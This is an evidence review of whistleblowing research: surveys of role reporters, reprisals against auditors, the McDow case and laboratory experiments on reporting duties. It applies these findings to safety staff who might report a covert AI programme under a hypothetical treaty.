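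People with audit-type duties were about 14 percentage points more likely to report than others, but roughly half of them still did not report the most serious wrongdoing they had seen. Some had good reason not to, since a colleague may already have reported it. Brown's "inaction rate" allows for this by counting only people who saw very or extremely serious wrongdoing, did not report it or deal with it themselves, and did not say that anyone else had reported it. The rate was 29% for all staff. Brown did not calculate it separately for people with oversight duties, although it would be a better guide to whether they do their job than a count of reports.

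The employer may matter as much as the role. Among 11 agencies that Brown studied more closely, the inaction rate ranged from 7% to 44%. Chance probably explains part of this range, because some agencies had few respondents who had seen serious wrongdoing, but it is wide enough to suggest that people with the same job description behave very differently in different agencies.

### Other explanations for the gap

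People in oversight roles come across more wrongdoing than their colleagues, partly because other employees bring it to them. *Whistle-blowing to internal auditors* describes a survey of 129 chief internal auditors at American manufacturing companies. In the previous two years, 71% of the auditors had received whistleblowing complaints, and 65% of the complaints turned out to be true when investigated.

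People who see more wrongdoing can appear more willing to report it, even when they are not. For example, two employees might each have a 20% chance of reporting any incident they see. Over two years, one sees a single incident and the other, an auditor, sees five. If the decisions are independent, the auditor has a 67% chance of reporting at least one incident (1 − 0.8⁵), compared with 20% for the other employee. In a survey that recorded only whether people had reported anything, the auditor would appear more than three times as willing to report.

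Brown reduced this problem by asking about only the most serious matter that each person had seen. Some of the problem remains, because the worst of five incidents is usually more serious than a single incident, and people report serious matters more readily. In *Characteristics of Organizational Climate and Perceived Wrongdoing Associated with Whistle-Blowing Decisions*, Miceli and Near (1985) used questionnaires from nearly 8,600 employees of 15 organisations and found that observers were more likely to report when the wrongdoing was serious and when they had convincing evidence of it. *The Role of Personality in Whistleblowing* (Fischer et al., 2024) also lists severity among the circumstances that raise reporting rates, along with financial incentives and a workplace that approves of reporting.

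Auditors can also get evidence more easily, since they can ask for the records. When someone receives a complaint officially, the person who complained knows that they have it. Four out of five of Brown's role reporters had learned of the matter in this way, so if they had not acted on the complaint, someone else would have known that they had received it. A safety engineer might have the same duty on paper, but if they came across signs of a covert programme alone, nobody else would know what they had seen.

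Employers also choose people for oversight jobs, and people choose to apply for them. Brown's role reporters had spent an average of 20 years in the public sector, compared with 15 for each of the other two groups. Some 82% of them earned at least 60,000 Australian dollars, whereas fewer than half of the others did. They also trusted management more and knew more about how to report. Any of these differences could make reporting easier, even for someone with no duty to report. A 26-year-old engineer on a temporary contract would still lack the standing that comes with 20 years' service if a treaty gave them that duty.

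These explanations don't rule out an effect of the role itself, but the duty to report could account for anywhere from very little to most of the 14-point gap.

### What reviews of many surveys found

*Making Sense of Whistle-Blowing's Antecedents* (Vadera, Aguilera and Caza, 2009) reviews the research and sorts the characteristics of individual whistleblowers by whether studies agreed about them. Its list of consistent predictors begins with viewing whistleblowing as a responsibility of one's role, followed by job performance, organisational position, pay, education and placing a value on whistleblowing. Results were mixed for gender, age, length of service, attachment to the employer and personal morality.

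Role responsibility made the consistent list but personal morality didn't, which suggests that organisations may get more reports by making it clear whose job reporting is than by looking for people of strong principle. However, the studies behind the role responsibility entry are more varied than the list implies. In one, Miceli and Near drew on a survey of American federal employees, a questionnaire from the Institute of Internal Auditors and answers from 1,952 women in federal jobs who had experienced sexual harassment. Observers were more likely to report when they saw reporting as part of their role. Treviño and colleagues found the same for people reporting their peers.

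The other two studies that Vadera and colleagues cite, one of Israeli soldiers and one of South Korean police officers, instead measured whether people believed that others who mattered to them thought they should report. A formal role may strengthen this social expectation, but the expectation can also exist without one. It can also work against a formal duty, if an engineer's teammates all expect silence.

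All these studies also rely on how people perceive their role. None compares people who were assigned a duty to report with similar people who weren't. Vadera and colleagues warn that surveys taken at one time can't establish causes, and that asking the same person about both attitudes and conduct can inflate the link between them. Someone who has just reported a colleague may well prefer to think that the job required it.

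*Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) is a meta-analysis of 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with whether people said they would report than with whether they had. The seriousness of the wrongdoing, one of the more dependable predictors, explained only about 3% of the variation in the final decision, according to Brown's account of the analysis. Fear of reprisal was associated with a weaker intention to report, but did not necessarily stop people who saw no alternative.

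Much of the evidence about roles consists of stated intentions. Vadera and colleagues describe a survey of 613 management accountants in which those moderately committed to their employer were more inclined to report than those with low or high commitment. The result is plausible, and would be worrying for a programme whose staff are strongly committed to it, but it concerns what accountants expected to do. Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, notes that researchers constantly repeat the warning that intentions may not predict behaviour, but hardly anyone has tested it since Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran.

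Belonging to a profession doesn't reliably raise reporting either. Fieger and Rice (2018), in *Whistle-blowing in the Australian Public Service*, analysed about 100,000 responses to a 2014 census of federal public servants. Using a statistical model that accounts for several characteristics at once, they identified various occupational and professional groups as "at risk" of low reporting. Employees from non-English-speaking backgrounds also reported less than expected. Fieger and Rice interpret the general pattern as a divide between insiders and outsiders, in which people who feel secure in their cultural or organisational status are more willing to report. Reporting was also less likely in smaller organisations.

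Most members of a profession do no oversight work, so the result is less relevant to people with reporting roles than to whether a professional code is enough to make members speak up. Status inside the organisation also seems to matter, and safety staff could easily lack it in a small, secretive programme whose other members see them as an obstacle.

### When people with reporting roles go outside

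People with reporting roles may be even less likely than other staff to take a matter outside the organisation. Brown could trace the route of 2,052 reporters, including those with personal grievances, and 324 of them had gone to an external body at some stage. These included 256 of the 1,413 non-role reporters (18%). That leaves 68 of the other 639 reporters (11%), almost all of whom were role reporters.

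Some of this difference comes from what the two groups reported. Brown counted reports to trade unions as external, along with those to watchdog agencies, outside hotlines, members of parliament and journalists. Workplace grievances such as bullying, which people often take to a union, made up 38% of non-role reports and 19% of role reports. The survey also left out people who had quit or lost their jobs, who may have reported externally more often.

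Whether or not reporting was part of their role, very few people reported outside their organization first (80, compared with 1,935 who first reported inside it). Among those who reported public-interest matters outside their role, 66% went first to their own supervisor and fewer than 1% to a government watchdog. When a watchdog received a report, it was on average about the fourth recipient.

Among non-role reporters, those who reported outside the organisation trusted management much less than those who reported inside it, with average scores of 2.6 and 3.2 out of 5. Brown found no such difference among role reporters. One explanation is that ordinary employees go outside after losing faith in the organisation, while people in oversight jobs may do so as a normal procedure, such as notifying a regulator. If so, that would be encouraging for a treaty, which would aim to make outside reports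 just as routine. However, only about 68 role reporters went outside, so the survey could easily have missed a real difference in trust.

The audit directors whom Miceli and colleagues surveyed were more likely to report wrongdoing to an external agency when they felt that it harmed the public or their co-workers, when it involved theft by relatively low-level workers, when few other people had observed it, or when their organisation was highly regulated.

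Theft by junior staff is probably the easiest case on this list to report, because the company is the victim and a director who calls the police is acting for the employer. Regulation may also make reporting easier, because a regulated company already deals with an outside agency that expects to hear from it. Harm to the public and a shortage of other witnesses have more to do with the director's conscience, since a director who knows that nobody else will report can't leave it to others.

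A covert AI programme would probably meet the conditions of public harm and few witnesses. It would not resemble theft by junior staff, because senior leaders would be responsible. Whether it resembled a regulated company would depend on the treaty, particularly on whether safety staff had dealt with the treaty body before they had anything to report.

Asking safety staff in advance whether they would use such a channel might not reveal much. An earlier study in New South Wales, which Brown cites, found that a third of public servants would prefer to report corruption to an outside body first. In Brown's survey, which covered many kinds of wrongdoing besides corruption, about 4% of the people who reported something had gone to an outside body first.

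## Surveys of how people with reporting roles are treated afterwards

People with a duty to report may still keep quiet if they expect to suffer for it. If having a reporting role made reprisals less likely, a treaty could give safety staff some protection by writing reporting into their jobs. Edirisinghe, a management researcher at Deakin Business School, points out that research has concentrated on what happens before and during a report. Few surveys compare what happens afterwards to role reporters and to other people who report. Brown's 2019 survey is the largest that does.

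### What the survey asked

The survey covered 36 public bodies and 10 businesses and non-profit organisations. Of its 17,778 respondents, 5,055 had reported the most serious wrongdoing they had seen. They rated how management and colleagues treated them afterwards, on a five-point scale from "very badly" to "very well". Another 3,604 managers and governance professionals described a case in which somebody else had reported wrongdoing.

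Among the reporters, 42% said that management, colleagues or both had treated them badly. The managers and governance professionals said this had happened to the reporter in 34% of the cases they described. Comparing the two sets of answers gives a partial check on bias, since a reporter who has fallen out with a manager may remember the treatment as worse than it was, and a manager who handled a case has a motive to remember it as better.

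About 82% of reporters experienced at least one harmful consequence. They most often mentioned stress, disruption to their work and isolation from colleagues. About 49% experienced at least one formal consequence, such as a lost promotion, a demotion or disciplinary action, but those treated badly were not usually dismissed. Some of the stress came from the reporting process itself rather than from reprisals.

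These rates may be lower than in a typical workplace, because the participating organisations were unusually interested in whistleblowing. About 74% of people who saw wrongdoing in the public bodies reported it, as did 69% in the private ones, whereas most studies find that around half do. The unusual sample matters less for comparisons between groups within the survey, and these comparisons are more useful for a treaty than the overall rate.

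### Having a role and having only a duty

The table gives the share of reporters in each of Brown's three groups who said management treated them quite badly or very badly. The groups are role reporters, people with only a professional or legal obligation, and people with neither. The last row gives the share of reporters treated badly in the cases that managers and governance professionals described.

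| | Reported as part of role | Outside role, under an obligation | Outside role, no obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary employees | 35% of 310 | 49% of 1,832 | 43% of 604 |
| Governance professionals | 25% of 329 | 40% of 375 | 46% of 168 |
| Managers | 25% of 400 | 40% of 231 | 40% of 98 |
| Cases involving someone else | 20% of 376 | 36% of 271 | 26% of 1,123 |

A quarter of the governance professionals and managers who reported as part of their job said that management treated them badly. People who reported outside their role fared worse. Brown gives a figure of 46% for governance professionals in this group, but it covers only the 168 who also felt no obligation to report. Including the 375 who did feel obliged lowers the figure to about 42%.

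Across all three groups, about 28% of role reporters said management treated them badly, compared with 46% of everyone else. Rank explains a little of this gap, because managers and governance professionals made up 70% of the role reporters but only 26% of the others. Comparing only people in the same kind of job reduces the gap from about 18 percentage points to about 15.

The results for ordinary employees matter most for a treaty, because a treaty can more easily create a legal duty to report than give an engineer the standing of an internal auditor. Of the employees who reported under an obligation, 49% said that management treated them badly, compared with 43% of those who reported without one. The whole difference comes from those who chose "very badly", the worst category, which was 28% of employees with an obligation and 22% of those without.

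The size of this difference is uncertain. A simple calculation puts it between about 1 and 10 percentage points, and the range would be wider if it allowed for people who share the same managers. Among governance professionals the order was reversed, and among managers there was no difference. But the cases that managers and governance professionals described showed a difference in the same direction as the employees' own answers, with a larger gap of 10 points. An obligation to report without an oversight role evidently did not lead to better treatment, and it may have been associated with worse treatment.

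That doesn't mean the obligation caused the bad treatment. Nobody assigned duties at random, and people are more likely to feel obliged to report serious matters, which may also provoke harsher reactions.

People without a duty to report can also choose to report only when it is safe. Suppose ten engineers each discover a violation, and five of them have managers who would punish a report. Without a duty, the five with tolerant managers report but only one of the others does, so one of the six reporters (17%) is punished. If all ten obey a duty to report, five of the ten (50%) are punished, even though the managers are no harsher.

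A treaty duty that worked could also raise the proportion of people who suffer after reporting, because it would bring in reports from the engineers with the most to fear. Treaty drafters therefore couldn't judge the duty by that proportion alone, but they would have to expect more people to need protection.

### Allowing for who the wrongdoers were

Role reporters may receive better treatment because of their role, or because of what they usually report. To separate the two, Brown used regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is associated with an outcome when the other factors are held constant. In the table, which covers about 2,370 reporters, a positive number means the factor is associated with worse treatment, and a negative number with better treatment.

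| Factor | Treatment by management | Treatment by colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Seniority of the wrongdoers | 0.25 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| How widely people knew who had reported | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Report mixed public-interest matters with workplace grievances | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Seriousness of the wrongdoing | 0.10 | 0.01 (not significant) |
| Number of people involved in the wrongdoing | 0.07 | 0.16 |
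| Number of people who reported it | −0.14 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Being a role reporter | −0.02 (not significant) | −0.12 |

With the other factors held constant, being a role reporter made almost no difference to how management treated people. The strongest factor was the seniority of the wrongdoers. On average, reporters rated their treatment by management 3.3 out of 5 when the wrongdoers were ordinary employees, but 2.2, close to "quite badly", when the wrongdoers were senior managers.

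Much of the 18-point gap therefore seems to reflect whom people reported. Management has more reason to welcome an auditor's report that a clerk is stealing than a report that the finance director is. Brown's 2008 survey found that role reporters mostly report people at or below their own level. An engineer who exposed a covert programme would be reporting its leaders, so the raw figure of 25% is probably much too optimistic for safety staff.

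The regression's list of factors does not include the reporter's rank, so any advantage managers have could have made the role look more protective than it is. Even so, the estimate for management was near zero. The regression also controls for how many people knew the reporter's identity, which could hide a real benefit of the role if organisations handle role reports more discreetly. The comparison group includes people who felt an obligation and people who didn't, so the regression can't show whether an obligation alone leads to worse treatment.

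Colleagues did treat role reporters somewhat better, most likely because they expect an auditor to report things but may see a warehouse worker who does so as choosing to make trouble. However, all seven factors together explained only 6% of the variation in how colleagues behaved. In the cases that managers and governance professionals described, the role made no significant difference to how either colleagues or management treated the reporter.

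Tolerant colleagues would be of some help to an engineer in a small, isolated team. But they can't stop a director from dismissing the engineer, and in a covert programme they might be taking part in the violation.

Reporters were treated much better when their identity stayed secret. They rated their treatment by management at 3.15 on average where nobody in the organisation knew who had reported, but at 1.97 where it was widely known. People who report as part of their job often can't stay anonymous, because an audit report comes from the audit team and a test result comes from whoever ran the test. Similarly, if only four people have access to a dangerous AI system, a report about it must have come from one of them.

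Reporters also rated management higher when the organisation had assessed the risks to them as soon as they reported, giving it an average of 3.8, compared with 2.5 when it had made no assessment. An assessment that began only after trouble had started made little difference. In *Organisational culture key to whistleblower wellbeing*, an article for IBAC, Victoria's anti-corruption commission, Brown adds that early assessment halved the total amount of harm reporters suffered. Some of that effect is probably due to the kind of employer that assesses risks, rather than to the assessment itself. Only 8% of reporters knew of any assessment in their own case.

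Brown found no sign that organisations with stronger written whistleblowing policies gave reporters more support. In the few cases where a relationship did appear, stronger policies tended to go with less support. A possible exception was organisations whose staff had little confidence in management's response, where a stronger support policy did seem to bring more support. A treaty duty to report would also begin as a written rule, and the leaders of a covert programme, unlike the employers in the survey, would have no interest in making it work.

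### Auditors and accountants as targets

Marcia Miceli, who also worked on the survey of audit directors, co-wrote a study of 490 internal auditors who had reported misconduct at their companies. According to *Whistle-blowers face retaliation*, a short news item about the results, about 8% said they had faced retaliation. This is far below the 25% of governance professionals in Brown's survey, but the questions differed. An auditor whose manager stops inviting them to meetings is being treated badly but might not call it retaliation.

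The misconduct also differed from a covert programme. Most cases involved waste of company resources, embezzlement, or employees taking bribes or kickbacks, which usually harm the company itself. Retaliation was more likely when stopping the wrongdoing would hurt the company's performance or when the wrongdoing harmed the public. Both would probably be true of a covert programme, since a report could end work the organisation depends on. But 8% of 490 is only about 39 people, so these comparisons rest on few cases.

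The study also found that auditors who complained anonymously and were later identified were more likely to face retaliation than those who had complained openly. Miceli suggested that management may see them as cowardly or disloyal. The auditors may also have chosen anonymity because they already expected trouble. Either way, Brown's finding that secrecy is associated with better treatment applies only while the person's identity stays secret, so a treaty body that offered anonymity would need to be able to protect it.

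There is less evidence on accountants. *Type of wrongdoing and whistle-blowing* (2011), a study of management accountants that focused on financial fraud, found no relationship between the type of wrongdoing and retaliation, contrary to earlier research. This need not conflict with the study of auditors, because financial fraud includes both theft from the company by a clerk and inflation of its profits by a director, and the company has a reason to punish someone who reports the director.

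Brown, citing Casal and Zalkind (1995), notes that organisations rely on professional staff such as auditors to be more likely to speak up. An employer that mistreats them may therefore lose some of its best sources of information. Casal and Bogui (2008), in *Predictors of responses to organizational wrongdoing*, asked management accountants how they would respond to wrongdoing. Those who saw reporting as part of their role were more inclined to report, whether they intended to stay in the job or leave it. Expected retaliation reduced their intention to report and stay, but is not listed among the predictors of reporting and leaving.

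This result concerns intentions, but it makes sense because a person who has already decided to resign has less to lose from an angry manager. It suggests that safety staff might be more willing to report if they had another job to go to. Another job would help only if they could leave, and a government running a covert programme might stop them from leaving or prosecute them afterwards.

### Reprisals aimed at the job itself

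Managers control what a role reporter's job consists of, so they can also act against role reporters in ways that would not apply to a warehouse worker, such as telling an auditor to change a finding, keeping the audit team out of a department or cutting its budget. A demand to change a finding usually comes before anyone receives the report, so it is not itself a reprisal, but punishing the auditor for refusing is one.

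Rittenberg's *Ethics and Pressure* analyses a 2015 worldwide survey of internal auditors. Of the 10,055 who responded to the question, 23% said that someone had directed them at least once to suppress or significantly modify a valid finding. Another 11% preferred not to answer. Rittenberg adds the two groups to get about a third, reasoning that refusing to answer may itself be a sign of intimidation. But people decline survey questions for many reasons, so 23% is the safer figure.

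The pressure often came from people who were supposed to receive the finding or defend it. Among heads of internal audit who had experienced pressure, 38% named the chief executive as a source, 12% the board and 6% the audit committee. Among junior auditors, 44% named the internal audit department itself. Rittenberg offers innocent explanations for some of this pressure, such as inexperienced auditors raising trivial points or writing them up badly. Still, a finding can evidently be dropped before it leaves the internal audit department.

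Auditors who resisted described pay cuts, involuntary transfers, dismissal and exclusion from important meetings. A few described penalties for the whole team, such as frozen pay for audit staff while other employees received raises, or the outsourcing of the entire department. Such penalties could lead an auditor's closest colleagues to oppose reporting the next difficult finding, even if other employees accept that auditors have to report.

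*Internal Auditors Face Intense Political Pressures to Influence Findings* (Wisconsin School of Business, 2015) summarises a separate survey of North American heads of internal audit by Rittenberg and Patricia Miller. The Journal of Accountancy reports that 494 took part. Nearly 55% said that someone had directed them to omit or modify an important finding, compared with 29% of heads of audit in the worldwide survey. Differences in wording and in who chose to reply may explain part of that gap, so the true rate is uncertain, but both surveys found that the problem was common.

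In the North American survey, 49% also said that someone had directed them not to audit high-risk areas. This may be the most effective way to prevent a report, because an auditor who never sees the evidence has nothing to report. The company then has nobody to punish, and surveys of reporters can't detect the problem. The leaders of a covert programme could do the same by giving safety staff access only to the systems that the treaty allows. A duty to report what they know would then produce no reports.

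Nearly 32% said someone had directed them to work in a low-risk area so that an executive could investigate or retaliate against another person. Executives can therefore also use oversight staff to retaliate against other people.

Brown points out that when an organisation mishandles a report that an accountant or auditor was obliged to make, the consequences can extend to the person's professional standing and accreditation. A chartered accountant under pressure to alter a finding may lose the job by refusing, or may lose the professional membership that later jobs depend on by complying. Most AI safety staff have no licence to lose by complying, but they also have no professional body to cite when they refuse.

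### The case of Sally McDow

Brown's 2019 report describes one case in which several of these methods were allegedly used. Sally McDow, a lawyer, had been head of compliance in a division of a large Australian energy company for four years when she told her superiors that other managers had asked her to falsify audit findings. The findings concerned high risks of breaking environmental and other laws. She said the managers also wanted her to present the altered version to people inside and outside the company, including investors.

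The account relies heavily on McDow's own words. She said that the company first gave the audit report to someone with a background in human resources, who dismissed her concerns although they involved engineering and legislation. When the board asked for an investigation, several senior people she had implicated received important roles in it, and a relative of one of them later reviewed technical issues. The terms of reference became so narrow that they no longer covered the problem. Outside experts eventually substantiated most of her allegations, but the company treated their review as irrelevant and kept it private, and the board declined to get further involved.

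Press reports identify the company as Origin Energy. Tired Earth's *Origin Energy ignores coal seam gas well leaks, whistleblower says* (2024) reproduces a Guardian article written while the case was before the court. According to the article, McDow alleged that after 35 senior managers heard at a meeting about unreported leaks and spills, she was under instructions not to mention the incidents in her audit reports. She then wrote directly to the chairman and enclosed 120 pages of evidence. Energy News Bulletin's *Perth Basin in Origin cover-up claims* dates her report to 2015 and says that she accused her manager of bullying her and the company of offering her a sham redundancy soon afterwards.

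Origin denied covering up any breaches and said it would defend the claim "vigorously", according to Mining Weekly's *Origin denies claims of compliance cover-up*. The company settled with McDow in 2017, after 18 months, so no court ruled on her allegations.

If her account is right, the company didn't need to forbid her to report, because it could decide who would investigate, what they could look at and whether anyone would read the result. Under most reporting rules, an auditor whom management has overruled goes to the board. In her case, the board received her evidence and did not resolve the matter.

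The case also shows why the 25% figure may not apply to the reports that matter most. McDow's original audit findings were clearly part of her role. Her complaint that managers wanted to falsify them went beyond routine compliance work, and someone in her position might well have said in a survey that she made it out of professional obligation rather than as part of her role. That answer would have put her in a group where 40% said management treated them badly. Similarly, a safety engineer might file test results for years without trouble and face reprisals only after reporting that someone had hidden them.

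Australian law has since become stronger. Under rules that took effect in July 2019, once a whistleblower points to evidence suggesting a reasonable possibility of reprisal, the company must prove otherwise. In 2025 ASIC, the Australian company regulator, obtained its first penalty for breaches of the whistleblower provisions, 7.5 million Australian dollars against the mining company TerraCom. In 2020 TerraCom had told the stock exchange and newspaper readers that a whistleblower's allegations were false, and it admitted that these announcements had harmed the whistleblower. The penalty came about five years after the announcements, a long delay for anyone whose work depends on their reputation.

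People who lose their jobs as McDow did are also hard for surveys to find. Brown's respondents all worked for participating organisations in 2017 or 2018, so the survey could include someone dismissed earlier only if one of those organisations had since hired them. About a quarter of the reporters described events at a previous employer, but an auditor who had left the profession after a dispute, or who was still looking for work, had no way to take part. The survey therefore probably understates the worst outcomes, and nobody knows whether it misses role reporters more often than others.

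## Experiments that give people a duty to report

The surveys can't separate the effect of a duty from the effect of the kind of person who takes an oversight job. Experimenters separate the two by randomly giving a duty to some people and not others. If the two groups then behave differently by more than chance would explain, the duty is the likely cause.

### How a duty could change behaviour

Suppose five engineers in a covert programme all notice that the programme is training an AI system with more computing power than a treaty allows. A duty to report could affect them in at least four ways, each leading to a different prediction.

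When several engineers know about a violation and nobody is specifically responsible for reporting it, each may wait for another to write to the treaty body. A duty that names the head of testing removes that person's reason to wait. Naming one person should therefore matter most when many people know about a violation, and hardly at all when one engineer finds it alone. A duty that covers all the engineers would do less, because each could still assume that somebody else had complied.

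A duty could also give an engineer an excuse, since it is easier to tell an angry team that you had to report than that you chose to. *Women and Whistleblowing* (Tilton, 2018), a law journal article on the design of whistleblower laws, describes someone in this position as a "reluctant reporter", who acts because the law requires it and not out of pride or greed. If the excuse works, colleagues should treat people who report under a duty less harshly than those who report by choice. The duty should then raise reporting most where colleagues are likely to learn who reported, and make little difference to an engineer who can stay anonymous.

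A duty to report may also deter people from staying silent, if the law punishes those who knew and said nothing. In that case, its effect should grow with the size of the penalty and the chance of being caught, and should disappear without a penalty. A penalty also gives people a reason to report suspicions that they don't take seriously themselves.

Finally, people may treat a duty as information about what is right. Legal scholars call this the expressive function of law. An engineer who can't decide whether reporting the programme would be responsible or disloyal may conclude that it is responsible because the treaty requires it. A duty that works this way should increase reporting even if nobody enforces it and nobody else learns who reported. It should have the most effect on undecided people.

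### A command with no penalty

Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, came close to isolating this last effect with a laboratory game at a German university. The 505 participants played in groups of five, and each person started with 100 points, worth 5 euro cents each. One player, A, could leave everyone with 100 points or move 40 of C's points to A and B, 20 each. D and E kept their 100 points either way.

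B, C and D knew what A had chosen, but E did not. The computer picked B, C or D at random, and if that player had decided to report, they lost 6 points and E learned of A's choice. E could then deduct points from A without losing any of their own. The instructions avoided words such as "misconduct" and "whistleblowing", but players evidently disapproved of the unequal split, since those playing E deducted far more points for it than for the equal one.

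In the basic version, reporting cost a player 6 points and earned nothing. Other groups played with either a reward for reporting or a fine for silence, set at 10 or 50 points. The command version had the same payoffs as the basic one, but its instructions added that B, C and D were obliged to inform E if A chose the unequal split. The table gives the share of players who decided to report.

| Version | All three players | B, who gained | D, who was unaffected | C, who lost |
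|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Command | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Fine of 10 points | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The command raised reporting by 22 percentage points. The design rules out most other explanations. Nobody could wait for someone else to report, because the computer had picked a single player whose decision counted. The players were anonymous and played only once, so they had no colleagues who might expect an excuse. The command carried no penalty, and a player who cared only about points would have ignored it.

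The effect is statistically significant but imprecise. Only 51 people could report in each version, and 17 did so in the basic version compared with 28 under the command. A simple calculation gives a range of about 3 to 40 percentage points for the true effect. When Schmolke and Utikal controlled for gender, personality and what players expected others to do, their estimate fell to about 10 points and was only weakly significant. That adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because a command can change what people expect of each other. Players expected 39% of the others to report in the basic version and 58% under the command.

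Of the 11 additional reporters, six had gained from the unequal split, four were unaffected and only one had lost, because most of the players who lost reported even without a duty to. The increase among players who gained is encouraging for a treaty, because the staff of a covert programme would typically resemble them, with salaries and perhaps shares that depend on the work continuing. But each group had only 17 people in each version of the experiment, and the increase among those who gained was significant only by a lenient test.

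The source of the command is a bigger obstacle to applying the result. Players read the command to report in the experimenters' instructions, which volunteers generally follow, and nobody told them not to report. Schmolke and Utikal accept that some players may already have had a general preference for following rules. In a covert programme, that preference might well favour silence, because an engineer's employer, possibly backed by the government, would forbid the report that the treaty requires.

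The stakes were also small. Reporting cost 30 cents, and players took home about 9 euros on average. A sentence in the instructions that gets someone to give up 30 cents for a principle may not get them to give up a career. Players also said in advance what they would do if A chose the unequal split, and only about 16 of the 101 players in A's position chose it, so most of the decisions remained hypothetical. But the money was real, so the answers are more informative than those from a survey about an imaginary workplace.

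### When silence has a price

Fines worked better than rewards on average, and both worked better than the command. The size of the fine or reward made no significant difference overall, probably because even the small ones made reporting the better choice for players with no interest in fairness. With a 10-point fine, a player lost 10 points by staying silent and 6 by reporting.

That calculation holds only if a silent player always pays the fine. Outside the laboratory, somebody first has to discover that the person knew. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, a 50-point fine costs a silent player 5 points on average, which is less than the 6 points it costs to report. The fine would have to be more than 60 points to make reporting cheaper. If reporting brings reprisals instead of a 6-point fee, the necessary fine could easily be larger than any court would impose.

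Schmolke and Utikal draw a similar conclusion. Governments want whistleblowers because they lack information about wrongdoing, which also means they are unlikely to know who kept quiet about it. Schmolke and Utikal therefore think rewards may be the better policy, despite the results of their own experiment, because people with information identify themselves to claim the money. They still see a place for commands, which raised reporting modestly at almost no cost and might, over time, change how people regard whistleblowers.

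An engineer who kept quiet about a covert programme would risk punishment only if the programme was later discovered and investigators could show what the engineer had known.

### What employees said they would do

The broadest comparison of duties with other legal tools is a set of experimental surveys by Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel. *The incentives matrix* (2010) surveyed a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees. As Schmolke and Utikal describe the design, everyone read the same basic story, in which an employee discovers that their employer is committing fraud. Depending on the version, the law protected employees from retaliation, imposed a duty to report, fined people for silence, or paid a low or a high reward. Participants then predicted what they and other people would do.

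The law made little difference to people who already felt strongly that they should report the fraud. Among those who felt no such obligation, high rewards and fines produced the greatest willingness to report. According to Tilton, outside incentives also mattered much more when participants saw the misconduct as minor, and in those cases money seemed more useful than a duty to report.

Rewards could also reduce reporting, as Feldman and Lobel found in some cases. They connect this with "crowding out", the tendency of payment to weaken a person's moral reasons for doing something. Schmolke and Utikal did not find this effect, perhaps because even their smaller reward more than covered the cost of reporting. The case for a duty over a reward therefore seems strongest for wrongdoing that people already find serious. Even then, a duty may add few reports, but a reward may also add few and could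 discourage some people from reporting.

A covert AI programme could contain both kinds of employee. An engineer who thinks the programme might cause a catastrophe already has a strong reason to report it, but a colleague who sees a harmless breach of an arbitrary limit on computing power has little reason to. These results suggest that a duty with no penalty would do little to persuade that colleague.

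Women responded more strongly than men to a legal duty and to protection from retaliation, while men cared more about the size of the reward. Tilton suggests that the difference may partly reflect rank, because women in companies are more likely to be junior to the person they would have to report. If so, a duty might also have more influence on junior men, which would matter for safety staff because many of them would be junior to the leaders of a covert programme.

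These are predictions about an imaginary employer, and participants overestimated themselves, since they expected to report more often than other people would. The finding on gender also looks unreliable. Women in the survey were more likely than men to say they would report, but in Schmolke and Utikal's laboratory experiment men were more likely to do it. Schmolke and Utikal add that the differences between the legal tools in the survey were rather small and gave no clear guidance for policy.

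The employee in the survey's story also had the duty simply as an employee, and Tilton notes that the survey did not connect it with any profession or status. The duty therefore resembled a law that requires all staff to report, and the results don't show what happens when reporting is a recognised part of someone's job.

### Whether colleagues forgive an expected objection

A duty to report works as an excuse only if colleagues accept it. *When are Do-Gooders Treated Badly?* (Wellman, Mayer and colleagues, 2016) tested the related idea that people resent an objection less when they expect someone in the objector's position to make it. The study looked at formal authority, and none of its participants judged an auditor or anyone else with a duty to object.

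In the first experiment, 239 working adults recalled a time when a co-worker had done something unethical and they had done nothing about it. The most common examples were theft, rudeness and sexual harassment. Participants were randomly assigned to describe another colleague who either had or had not taken a stand, and who had either a lot of formal authority or none. They then rated how warm that colleague seemed on a seven-point scale.

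Colleagues without authority scored 4.1 for warmth if they had objected and 4.6 if they had stayed quiet. Those with authority scored 4.4 if they had objected and 4.0 if they had not. Participants thought it more reasonable and appropriate for someone with authority to object, which explained part of the difference in warmth. People whose position others associate with objecting may therefore lose some goodwill by staying silent.

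In the second experiment, 186 employees chose between three candidates for a hotel job. Wellman and colleagues had written the profiles so that the white man was clearly the best qualified and the other two, a black man and a white woman, fitted unflattering stereotypes. Participants then read about an earlier participant who had either completed the task or refused because it was biased. Refusing reduced a low-ranking person's warmth score by 1.9 points and a high-ranking person's by 1.1, a drop about 40% smaller.

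Participants also rated how likely they would be to insult, pressure or shun this person if they worked together, from 1 (very unlikely) to 7 (very likely). The average for a low-ranking person was 1.4 if the person had complied and 1.9 if the person had refused. For a high-ranking person, refusing made no significant difference. All these averages are close to the bottom of the scale, either because few people intended to behave badly or because few would admit it.

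A third experiment measured behaviour as well as intentions. Each of 134 students worked on a business case about a company that planned to sell handmade rugs, and exchanged scripted messages with three teammates they believed were real. In half of the sessions, a teammate who was either the team's appointed leader or an ordinary member refused to finish the work because children might have made the rugs. Students then wrote feedback that they thought the teammate would read. One student called the refusal selfish and doubted that the person would keep a job afterwards, while another thanked the objector for raising a problem that everyone else had ignored.

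Again, when a leader objected, warmth toward them fell about half as much as it did when an ordinary member objected. Wellman and colleagues report that the difference appeared in both intended and actual sanctions. Caution could explain part of it, since people may soften their criticism of a leader even when they are just as annoyed.

These results fit the survey finding that colleagues treat role reporters slightly better than other reporters. They also suggest that the excuse depends on what colleagues believe about the position, and a treaty can't change those beliefs just by adding a clause to a contract. If the other engineers have never heard of the duty or think it illegitimate, they have no reason to expect an objection. Wellman and colleagues also tested expertise as a source of power and found a similar but weaker pattern. Safety engineers usually have more expertise than formal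 authority, so they might get only part of the benefit a leader gets.

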